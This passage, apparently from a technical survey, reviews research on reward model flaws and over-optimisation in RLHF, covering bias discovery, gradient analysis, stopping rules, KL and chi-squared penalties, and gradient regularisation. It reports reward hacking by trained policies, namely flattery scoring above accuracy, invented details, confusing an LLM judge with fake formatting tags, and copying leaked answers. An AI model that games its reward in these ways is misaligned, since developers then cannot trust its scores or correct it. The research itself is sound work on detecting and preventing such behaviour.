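A developer who had listed only length would have called this a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a real correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true value of every answer is known. The outcome also depends on the policy the developer trains. They recommend training policies on both the old and the corrected reward, then measuring how several other qualities change, including at least confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind. As they acknowledge, their remedy still depends on a list of qualities. It does not measure changes in qualities outside that list.

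Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for unlisted qualities. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), a language model uses sampled answers and their scores to propose qualities that the reward model may reward. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each quality, and further rounds test variations of the most promising proposals. A quality counts as a bias if it raises the score but lowers the answer's preference rating from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is used as a substitute for human judgment.

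The search covered 20 topics and one reward model, which led a public ranking at the time. It produced 17 candidates, of which 10 held up on new prompts. One was putting three spaces between words in answers about politics. Few people would have thought to test that, and the search found it partly by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, which led the language model to suggest spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. Another candidate, invented quotations from officials, led the researchers to test false details about made-up events. Adding these details raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points on average, although Claude preferred the falsified answers in only 16 percent of pairs.

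He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to make better guesses about which behaviours explain why one answer ranked above another. They added each proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and rewarded proposals that moved both scores as predicted. In one typical case, this raised the share of successful proposals from 32 to 48 percent, so about half still failed.

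They then retrained three reward models on pairs in which they had added one of the suspicious behaviours, such as padding or a show of expertise, to the rejected answer. One model's score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 76.2, so the suspicious behaviours accounted for less than a third of the gain.

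Neither search is exhaustive. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that their method seldom proposes qualities that are rare in the sampled answers, but a policy may start to produce such qualities only later in training. Some of the qualities they found, such as triple spacing, may be too rare in a policy's outputs for training to reinforce.

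## Which reward errors change the result of training

Developers usually compare reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score, but this poorly predicts the quality of the trained policy. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar accuracy on three standard benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to help when they came from a different base model than the policy.

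Part of the explanation is that benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, whereas training pushes the model toward whatever answers the reward model scores highly, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Shang and colleagues add that ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, though some errors ruin a training run, some make no difference, and a few speed it up.

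### How an output gains probability

Their model has one prompt and a finite list of possible outputs. Each output y has a fixed list of numbers φ(y), called its features, and the policy produces it with probability

π(y) = exp(φ(y)·θ) / Σ exp(φ(z)·θ)

where the sum runs over all outputs z. The quantity φ(y)·θ is the output's *logit*. Adding 1 to one output's logit multiplies its odds against any other output by about 2.7. A real language model is more complicated, because its features change during training and it learns from many prompts at once.

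As training follows the gradient of the average proxy reward, the logit of y changes at the rate

π(y)A(y)|φ(y)|² + Σ π(z)A(z) φ(z)·φ(y)

where A is the proxy advantage and the sum now runs over the outputs other than y. The first term is the output's own contribution, which depends on how common it is as well as on its advantage. The second comes from outputs with similar features, and represents the effect of the parameters that outputs share. When all features have length 1 and no two outputs overlap, only π(y)A(y) is left.

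We can tell from this equation which errors matter. The average proxy reward never falls during this kind of training, so an output that starts below the average always has a negative advantage. If the average is 0 and a reply that deserves −1 gets −0.5, the error is harmless because the reply loses probability either way. An error in a below-average score can still matter if the output is actually the best one, which the policy then fails to learn, or if it resembles high-scoring outputs closely enough to gain probability along with them.

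The factor π(y) also makes errors on very improbable outputs benign in a short training run. But Shang and colleagues can guarantee this only for outputs whose starting probability is below a threshold, and that threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the same errors may matter in a long run.

The familiar harmful error is giving a bad output the highest reward. But a bad output that the policy produces often can also do harm if its reward is above average, even when the reward model correctly ranks the best output higher. The policy may then keep producing the bad output for most of the run. Conversely, scoring a common, middling output too low can help, because the policy is less likely to keep producing it.

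### Stalling at a middling output

In one of Shang and colleagues' experiments, a policy chooses among five outputs that share no features. The best has a ground-truth reward of 1, a middling one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. The policy's average reward is exactly zero at the start. The table compares training on the ground-truth reward with training on a proxy whose only error is to give the middling output −1.

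| Output | Starting probability | Initial change in logit, ground-truth reward | Initial change in logit, wrong proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Middling | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

Under the ground-truth reward, the middling output has a smaller advantage than the best one, but the policy produces it ten times as often, so its logit rises eight times as fast. The best output therefore loses probability from the start, even though its logit is also rising.

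If we solve the equation forward from these values, the best output's probability falls from 5 percent to about 0.02 percent, while the probability of the middling output rises to nearly 100 percent. By then almost every output earns 0.8, so the advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. At the experiment's step size, the policy would take more than 100,000 steps to reach the best output, whereas with the wrong proxy the best output's probability passes 80 percent within 150 steps.

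Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be made arbitrarily long by lowering the best output's starting probability. But the proof covers only extreme cases. With these rewards, the best output has to start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad outputs have to make up between 4 and 8 percent of the total. The guaranteed ratio between the two training times also grows slowly, only about tripling when the best output is made a million times rarer. The experiments are better evidence that stalls can happen in less extreme conditions, and they gave similar results when the researchers estimated the gradient from samples.

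Whether marking down the middling output helps also depends on how similar it is to the best one. If their features point in opposing directions, marking it down can help, because every step towards the middling output makes the best one less likely, and the policy may never reach it. If the two are similar, like a proof with one small gap and a complete proof, learning the middling output can help the policy find the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that when the outputs are very similar, a proxy with this error can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one.

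### Why the best direction may not lead to the best result

A developer who measured gradient alignment at the start of this experiment would reject the wrong proxy. The cosine between the rejected proxy's gradient and the ground-truth gradient is −0.16, an angle of about 99 degrees, so the first small step lowers the ground-truth reward. That step takes probability away from the middling output, and almost half of that probability goes to the bad outputs.

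Grading the outputs with both rewards would be only a little more encouraging. The correlation between the rewards is 0.25, and its square, the fraction of the best possible gain in the small-step calculation, is 0.06. The correlation and the cosine have different signs because a plain gradient step gives extra weight to common outputs. Both measures correctly describe the start of training, when the average ground-truth reward falls slightly for about 40 steps. It then rises quickly, and before step 150 it overtakes the average for the policy trained on the ground-truth reward itself, which by then is nearing 0.8, where it stalls.

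Baker's criterion leaves out how a reward affects later learning because his agent doesn't learn by trial and error. The agent knows the contract and the state, chooses the effort that pays best, and isn't limited by earlier choices, so paying for true value would give the first-best outcome. But a policy in training can learn only from outputs it still produces, so a step that raises the current reward can also remove outputs that later progress depends on. Gradient alignment measures a step's immediate effect but not this later harm, and alignment itself also changes during training.

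This is a weak reason to prefer a misaligned proxy. The wrong proxy works here because it gives the best output the highest reward and the policy produces that output often enough to learn from it. If the policy never produced the best output, the wrong proxy would give all other outputs the same reward and the policy would learn nothing, whereas training on the ground-truth reward would still bring it to 0.8. Developers seldom know in advance which case applies to a prompt.

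### A test with 13 reward models

To test whether the theory helps in choosing a reward model, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with compared answers. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the ground-truth reward. The table below shows the results for four of the 13 reward models, and its last four columns give the change in average ground-truth reward.

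| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias-8B | 86.4% | +0.28 | +0.38 | +0.24 | +2.19 |
| GRM-3B | 85.0% | +0.37 | +0.46 | +0.22 | +2.26 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 82.8% | +0.22 | −1.95 | +0.28 | −0.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 77.8% | +0.33 | +0.40 | +0.28 | +2.01 |

InternLM2 was the sixth most accurate of the 13 reward models. Training against it produced the best policy for OLMo and the worst for each of the other three language models. After this training, Llama-3.2-1B wrote answers that a GPT judge preferred to the original model's only 0.9 percent of the time. Gemma-2B was the least accurate reward model, but it produced the second-best policy for two of the four language models.

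Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* does not count a wrong ranking as a mistake if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average on that prompt. Suppose the policy's answers average 5, and the reward model gives the preferred answer 3 and the rejected one 4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would discourage answers like the rejected one anyway. The measure depends on the policy, so the developer has to sample some of the policy's answers first.

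Rank correlations computed from their published results show how well each measure ranked the 13 reward models by the policies they produced. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was about 0.14 with ordinary accuracy and 0.29 with harm-aware accuracy. For Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from −0.11 to just under 0.4, the highest value for any of the four language models. It barely changed for OLMo (−0.21 to −0.18) and stayed at 0.34 for Qwen. That Qwen model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so its average was probably so low that few of the dataset's answers fell below it. In that case, harm-aware accuracy would count almost the same errors as ordinary accuracy.

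With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so none of these values is clearly different from zero. For both Llama models, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy was also the best one to train with. Choosing by ordinary accuracy would have meant using OffsetBias and losing 26 percent of the possible gain on the larger Llama and 18 percent on the smaller. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy would have increased the loss from 16 to 22 percent. These choices depended on very few examples, since accuracy was measured on 500 prompts and GRM beat OffsetBias by only one to four of them.

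Harm-aware accuracy also failed to identify InternLM2 as a problem, ranking it in the middle of the reward models for Llama-3.2-1B. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help either. When the researchers measured accuracy on a general benchmark instead of the training prompts, the correlations were negative. Shang and colleagues conclude that evaluating reward models reliably is still an open problem, and suggest that rankings may carry too little information about the ground-truth reward.

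### Partial credit

The theory is more directly useful for tasks with several requirements, where a developer has to decide whether to reward outputs that meet only some of them. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. In one case, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

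With partial credit, the model learned only the instruction it already followed more often. Responses that met one requirement were common and middling, like the output worth 0.8 in the experiment with five outputs. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model could learn both instructions, but in about half of the runs it learned neither, because it had too few fully correct responses to learn from.

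When the model started with similar chances of following each instruction, both rewards tended to work well. But the starting chances do not fully determine the result. For some other pairs, one instruction was much easier at first, yet partial credit taught both quickly, and in one of these cases the all-or-nothing reward failed. Similarity between the instructions may matter here, if learning the easier one also helps with the harder one. Shang and colleagues mention that other researchers compromised by giving partial credit until the model sometimes succeeded fully, then switching to all-or-nothing rewards.

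### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still make training slow if it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores. The *reward variance*, which is the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's outputs for a prompt, measures how spread out these scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the starting reward variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the proxy and the ground-truth reward, however accurate the reward model is.

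To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against five ordinary reward models and an artificial one that kept the ground-truth ranking but squeezed the scores together. On the policy's own outputs, with all rewards on a common scale, the ordinary models had accuracies of 59 to 66 percent and variances of 0.31 to 0.63, while the artificial one had an accuracy of 100 percent and a variance of 0.11.

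Training on the artificial reward model raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. Early in training, a proxy raised it more than training on the ground-truth reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. The gain in ground-truth reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to including the artificial model, which was designed to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could then decline.

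A reward model's variance depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. The right ranking also depends on how a developer uses the reward model. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several finished answers does not need a wide spread of scores, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that purpose.

Under the ground-truth reward, the variance collapses during training, once nearly all outputs are the same, so low starting variance does not explain the stall at the middling output. In that experiment the ground-truth reward starts with a variance of 0.82, while the wrong proxy starts with only 0.19 and is still faster. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts rewards to increase their variance under the initial policy, which calls for caution because a larger variance at the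 start may not last.

### When a developer can correct the scale

In a contract, a measure that varies only by small amounts does no harm, because the principal can raise b. A developer can do much the same if the reward model's only error is to compress all its scores. Suppose it gives four replies 5.3, 5.1, 4.9 and 4.7 when the correct scores are 8, 6, 4 and 2. The variance is a hundredth of what it should be, but multiplying the rewards by ten restores every advantage exactly. Any KL penalty then has less weight relative to the reward, so the developer may need to increase it too.

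If scores are close together on some prompts and far apart on others, a single multiplier large enough for the first kind makes the updates on the second kind too large. GRPO addresses this by dividing by the standard deviation, which amounts to setting a separate b for each prompt. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that this can speed up learning when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong and prompts interfere little with one another. In their experiments on mathematics problems, normalization helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion.

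Rescaling cannot separate real differences from noise. If four equally good replies receive 5.01, 5.00, 5.00 and 4.99 because of random error, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, as large as if the replies differed in quality. Rescaling has the same limit in the contract, which depends on how strongly the measure responds to effort relative to its noise. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying rewards can amplify noise in the estimated gradient, and report that it did not change their results in preliminary tests. They suggest combining better scaling with more samples per prompt, or training the reward model to leave wider gaps between good and bad answers.

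Penalties cause a further problem on prompts with low reward variance. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured what contributed to each update. The reward contributed more as the variance grew, while the KL penalty and a bonus for varied outputs contributed about the same amount throughout. The penalty and the bonus therefore dominated the updates on low-variance prompts, pushing the policy in directions unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that models trained this way could drift into reasoning that looked varied but was much the same for every prompt. They addressed this by skipping the prompts with the lowest variance at each step, which improved performance on tasks from planning to web navigation.

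No reward multiplier would prevent the policy from stalling at the middling output. In the model with exact gradients, multiplying every reward by ten makes the policy follow the same path ten times as fast, so the probability of the best output still falls to 0.02 percent, or about one in 5,000 samples. Most groups of 16 replies would then consist entirely of the middling output, leaving GRPO no differences in reward to magnify.

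## How alignment changes as the proxy is optimised further

In Baker's linear model, the angle between value and the measure is the same however hard the agent works. If it is below 90 degrees, a higher piece rate always produces more value, and the surplus eventually falls only because the extra effort costs more than the value it adds. When a policy is trained on a proxy reward, however, the ground-truth reward itself may start to fall while the proxy reward still rises, which is called over-optimisation.

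Alignment can fall for two main reasons. The policy may run out of changes that raise both rewards, even though the reward model is no more wrong than it was at the start. Or the policy may begin to write outputs that the reward model misjudges more badly than earlier ones. These causes have different remedies, but a developer who grades outputs twice will see a falling correlation in both cases, like the one Ye and Benton found.

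### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the first cause geometrically. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They consider an agent that moves between states, such as the squares of a grid, and chooses an action in each. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The average reward is the sum of the frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that state. The rewards therefore define a direction, and training on them means moving the point as far as possible in that direction.

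Only some points are possible, because frequencies cannot be negative and must fit how the environment moves the agent. The possible points form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Part of a reward's direction may point out of the space that contains the polytope, where no policy can go. Karwowski and colleagues remove that part from both rewards and measure the angle between what remains. This *projected angle* is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

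For a single prompt, removing that part means subtracting the average score over all possible replies. The cosine of the projected angle is then the correlation between the two rewards, with every reply weighted equally. Double grading instead weights each reply by how often the current policy writes it, so its result can change during training even if the projected angle doesn't.

### A fall in true reward at a fixed angle

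Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, one wrong, one accurate and one flattering. The ground-truth reward gives them 0, 3 and 2, and the proxy gives them 0, 2 and 3. The projected angle between the two rewards is 38 degrees. With three replies, the polytope is a triangle. A policy that starts at the triangle's centre and follows the steepest path up the proxy passes through these points.

| Stage | Wrong | Accurate | Flattering | Proxy reward | Ground-truth reward |
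|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Wrong reply gone | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At first, the policy moves probability from the wrong reply to the other two, which raises both rewards. Once the wrong reply's probability reaches zero, the path is at the edge of the triangle, and the policy can raise the proxy only by replacing accurate replies with flattering ones. The correlation between the two rewards over the policy's own outputs has then fallen from 0.79 to −1, although the reward model's scores have not changed.

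The ground-truth reward can fall at a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. In this example, the second angle is 19 degrees. Any proxy within 19 degrees of the ground-truth reward would rank the accurate reply above the flattering one, and the ground-truth reward would rise all the way to 3. In larger problems, the steepest path meets many faces and turns at each. Karwowski and colleagues prove that it turns further and further from the proxy's direction, which is why more optimisation makes a fall more likely. Real training methods follow this path only roughly.

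### How often it happens, and when to stop

To see how common such falls are, the researchers simulated small environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. They made ten proxies for each ground-truth reward by mixing it with an unrelated reward in different proportions, then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The ground-truth reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 data points. This figure counts falls of any size and depends on the mixture of environments and proxies, so it is not the probability that a given reward model will fail.

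A developer can avoid these falls by stopping training in time. Let α be the largest projected angle the developer thinks possible. At each stage, the developer divides the proxy reward gained per unit of distance the policy moves in the polytope by the gain per unit from moving straight along the proxy's direction. Training should stop when this ratio drops below sin α. In the three-reply example, the ratio drops from 1 to 0.33 at the edge of the triangle. If α is 38 degrees, sin α is 0.62, so training stops at the edge, where the ground-truth reward peaks.

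The rule works because the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the policy's next step and the proxy. If that angle and α add up to more than 90 degrees, the step would lower at least one ground-truth reward that the developer considers possible. As long as the gains per unit of distance keep shrinking, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case.

In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall but lost, on average, between 10 and 44 percent of the ground-truth reward, depending on the environment. In the random networks, the median loss was close to zero, but a minority of runs lost a great deal. In a grid with a cliff to avoid, the median loss was over 40 percent. Most runs had no fall to prevent, so stopping early often reduced the reward without any benefit. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

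If the real angle is larger than α, the guarantee disappears, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from how the reward model learned or from expert judgments. The angle is hard to estimate for a language model because it depends on everything the policy could write, and an expert who grades current outputs sees only a part of that.

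### Using a correlation instead of an angle

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy correlate with the ground-truth reward on the behaviour of a *base policy*, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. When the researchers trained on the proxy alone, the correlation broke down and the ground-truth reward fell below the base policy's. The same happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in language-model training.

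Their remedy is to penalise the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) between the two policies' visit frequencies. For a single prompt, this is E[δ²], where δ is again the relative change in each reply's probability. The KL divergence is about half as large for small changes, but the two can differ enormously for large ones. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 would have a χ² of about 100,000.

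A bound on χ² also limits how far the ground-truth reward can fall short of the proxy. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)

In the three-reply example, ρ is 0.79. When the policy has just stopped giving the wrong reply, χ² is 0.56 and the right-hand side is 0.13, so the ground-truth reward must have risen. At the end of training, χ² is 2 and the right-hand side is −0.03, so a rise is no longer guaranteed. With a higher correlation, the policy can move further before losing this guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise show that a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. In their experiments, penalties on visit frequencies gave better ground-truth rewards than penalties on the choice of action in each state. The action penalties were hard to tune in some environments.

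*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents a training method that repeatedly finds the least favourable true reward consistent with the proxy's correlation to it, then improves the policy on that reward. Karwowski and colleagues had derived a similar objective for a known angle between the proxy and the true reward.

### Errors that appear as the policy moves

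In the three-reply example, a developer could have found the flaw on the first day, because the proxy already preferred flattery to accuracy. Grading early outputs is less help when the reward model errs on outputs unlike any it learned from. Gauthier and colleagues describe this second cause by writing the proxy reward as the ground-truth reward plus an error. The gradient then splits in the same way:

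∇J_proxy = ∇J_true + ∇J_error

They call the last term the *hacking gradient*. The policy follows the sum because the proxy's score doesn't separate the two parts.

A small step along the proxy gradient, ∇J_true + ∇J_error, changes the ground-truth reward in proportion to |∇J_true|² + ∇J_true·∇J_error. The reward falls only if the error gradient opposes the true gradient strongly enough to make this expression negative. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 0) and the error gradient is (−1, 2). The proxy gradient is then (2, 2), which is 45 degrees from the true gradient. Once the policy has made most of the easy improvements, the true gradient may have shrunk to (0.5, 0). With the same error gradient, the proxy gradient is now (−0.5, 2), which is 104 degrees from the true gradient. A small step along the proxy gradient therefore lowers the ground-truth reward. The error gradient may also have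 grown if the policy has moved to outputs on which the reward model is less accurate.

### When retraining comes too late

Developers often respond by retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can fail because each correction comes after the policy has changed. The policy increasingly produces outputs that the reward model scores too highly. People, or a model standing in for them, compare these outputs with others, and retraining corrects the scores. By then, the policy can shift to other outputs that the reward model has not yet been trained to score accurately. When this cycle leads away from what people want, Gauthier and colleagues call it *alignment collapse*.

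They propose *foresighted policy optimisation*, which adjusts each score for what retraining would do to it. If the reward model overrates an output, training on that output should bring its score down, so a policy that looked one round ahead would value it less. In the simplest version, the adjustment is

−(r − U)|g|²

where r is the current score, U is the true one, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. The factor |g|² reflects how far a training step can shift the score.

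The exact theory uses a broader adjustment, which credits an output for raising the reward model's later scores on all the policy's outputs. This credit might in principle encourage a policy to mislead the reward model. The simplified version counts only an output's effect on its own score.

The true score U is usually unknown, so the researchers also tested a version that estimates the error from how the reward model's preferences changed in its latest update. They trained Llama-3.2-1B as the policy for 500 rounds. In each round the policy wrote eight short replies, and the researchers used the one with the highest adjusted score to train the policy and retrain the reward model. A Qwen model then compared the resulting policies' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness.

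| Comparison with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Adjustment uses the reward model's own changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version was trained with information that ordinary training lacked, so its win rate does not measure the value of foresight alone. Its "true preferences" came from a frozen copy of the original Llama model and favoured text to which this copy assigned high probability. The adjustment may therefore have worked partly as another penalty on drift from that model. The second version is the practical one, but the evidence for it is weak. Its advantage has a p-value of 0.029 in a one-sided test, or 0.057 in a two-sided test.

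Simpler measures also helped. In a small simulation where the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, ordinary training collapsed when the reward model had two layers of 32 units. Widening the layers to 256 units largely prevented the collapse, as did keeping all past data for retraining. Keeping the latest 500 examples instead of only the latest one did not help consistently. Collapse seems to happen only when the reward model is too small, or is retrained on too little past data, to stay accurate at points the policy no longer chooses.

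### Damage from a weaker penalty

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the proxy's errors. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens as the penalty weakens, assuming that training finds the best policy for its objective. That policy multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the proxy reward and β is the weight on the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the proxy overrates a reply by N, the reply gets an extra factor of e^(N/β). An error of 2 multiplies the reply's odds by 7.4 at β = 1, by 55 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.2.

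Suppose a policy gives an ordinary reply 89.9 percent of the time, a good one 10 percent and a bad one 0.1 percent. Their ground-truth rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the bad reply a 2.

| β | Share of bad replies | Proxy reward | Ground-truth reward | Ground-truth reward with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
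| 1 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 32% | 1.22 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.00 | −0.99 | 1.00 |

Before training, the proxy and ground-truth rewards have a correlation of 0.95. Moderate optimisation quadruples the ground-truth reward, and the proxy's flaw does little harm. With strong optimisation, however, almost all the replies are bad.

If the rewards are bounded, the gap between the last two columns cannot grow exponentially for long, and here it levels off at 2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the gap as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β, which is true of the factor on each overrated reply. Their general bound multiplies the typical size of the error under the base policy by a constant, which may be as large as e^(2M/β)/β if no reward exceeds M in size. With M = 1, the constant is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 12,000 at β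 = 0.25, which is too large for the bound to be useful when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

The same theory extends double grading beyond the first small step. A developer can score the base policy's outputs with both graders, weight each output by e^(r/β), and predict the ground-truth reward after optimal training at any β. In experiments where a single reward model served as both proxy and ground truth, these estimates usually stabilised with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, but needed more when β was small. Rare outputs also matter most under strong optimisation. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 replies has a 37 percent chance of containing no bad reply. If it contains none, the developer would predict a ground-truth reward of about 1 at β = 0.1, when the real result is −0.99.

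Actual training may do less harm than the formula implies, because it does not reach the optimum. In tests on summaries and safe replies, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that three common training methods, including GRPO, gained much less reward than the theory allows for the same KL divergence. They did not test flawed rewards.

According to the theory, averaging several reward models helps if their errors cancel out on average. As more models are added, the ground-truth reward of a policy trained on the mean score then approaches that of one trained on a perfect proxy, and the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for n reward models. Suppose only one of five reward models overrates the bad reply, giving it a 2 while the others give it −1. The mean is −0.4, and training discourages the reply at every β. If all five give it a 2, the mean is still 2 and averaging changes nothing.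 Reward models often share a base model and training data, so shared mistakes are likely, as they were among the language models used as judges.

### Staying where the reward is flat

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to keep the policy in regions where the proxy is accurate, without requiring it to stay close to its starting point. They assume that similar answers deserve similar scores, so if the proxy's score jumps between two similar answers, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy that depends on such a jump is on a narrow peak, where a small change in its parameters greatly reduces its reward.

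One method subtracts a multiple of |∇J_proxy|², the squared length of the gradient, from the training objective to avoid narrow peaks. At each step it computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. It uses the difference between the two gradients to find how to make the gradient shorter. This raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes over seven seconds.

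The penalty acts on the gradient's length, not its angle to the ground-truth gradient, so its usefulness depends on whether the reward model's scores are more accurate when the gradient is short. In a summarisation task, both the gradient's length and the reward model's error on the policy's outputs fell late in each phase of training. The researchers then compared penalties by training Qwen2.5 models to follow general instructions and to solve school mathematics problems.

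| Penalty | Instructions, 3B model: win rate | Mathematics, 1.5B model, exact checker: accuracy | Mathematics, 1.5B model, language model as judge: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL divergence | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient length | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The differences were largest when a language model was the judge. Smaller policies trained without a penalty learned to confuse this judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. On the instruction tasks, the advantage over a KL penalty was under two points for the two smaller models. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about similar answers is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

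Ackermann and colleagues warn that the gradient penalty could favour a peak that is broad but wrong. The experiment by Deng and colleagues with leaked answers may be an example. Copying the leaked answers earned full reward on every problem, and small changes to the policy would probably not have altered that. After one pass through the data, the average reward on prompts without the leak was 0.39 with the penalty and 0.19 in ordinary training. After the second pass, it was zero in both cases. Deng and colleagues may not have tuned the penalty as carefully as Ackermann and colleagues did.

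Deng and colleagues also measured how much the main direction of change in the parameters turned between steps 20 and 80. In a run without leaks, the similarity between the two directions was about 0.8 on average. In the run that learned to copy, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. A developer might be able to use such a turn to detect a change in alignment without collecting new grades. But the evidence so far is a single comparison, and the direction might also turn because the policy has learned something useful.

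### How far a starting measurement can be trusted

Good alignment at the start still helps. Most of the proxies that Karwowski and colleagues simulated never caused a fall in true reward, and their stopping rule gave up the least reward when the angle was small. Under the χ² bound, a high correlation gives a guarantee for policies that stay close to the base policy. Shang and colleagues proved that, in training runs of limited length, a reward model that misjudges only rare outputs may do no harm.

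Runs that look the same at the start can end differently. Moya and colleagues simulated policies with the same initial rate of accepted answers and the same share of wrong answers among those accepted. The runs differed only in where the rejected answers lay relative to the others, which affects how learning to avoid one answer changes the probability of the rest. In one run, the share of correct answers rose briefly and then declined, while in another it was still rising when the simulation ended.

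Testing a proxy during training gives better evidence, but only for about as much training as the test covered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed proxies, then trained new policies on the repaired proxies for longer than the repair had taken. Performance held up for most of the proxies, but in the blood glucose control simulation it deteriorated with substantially longer training. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair.
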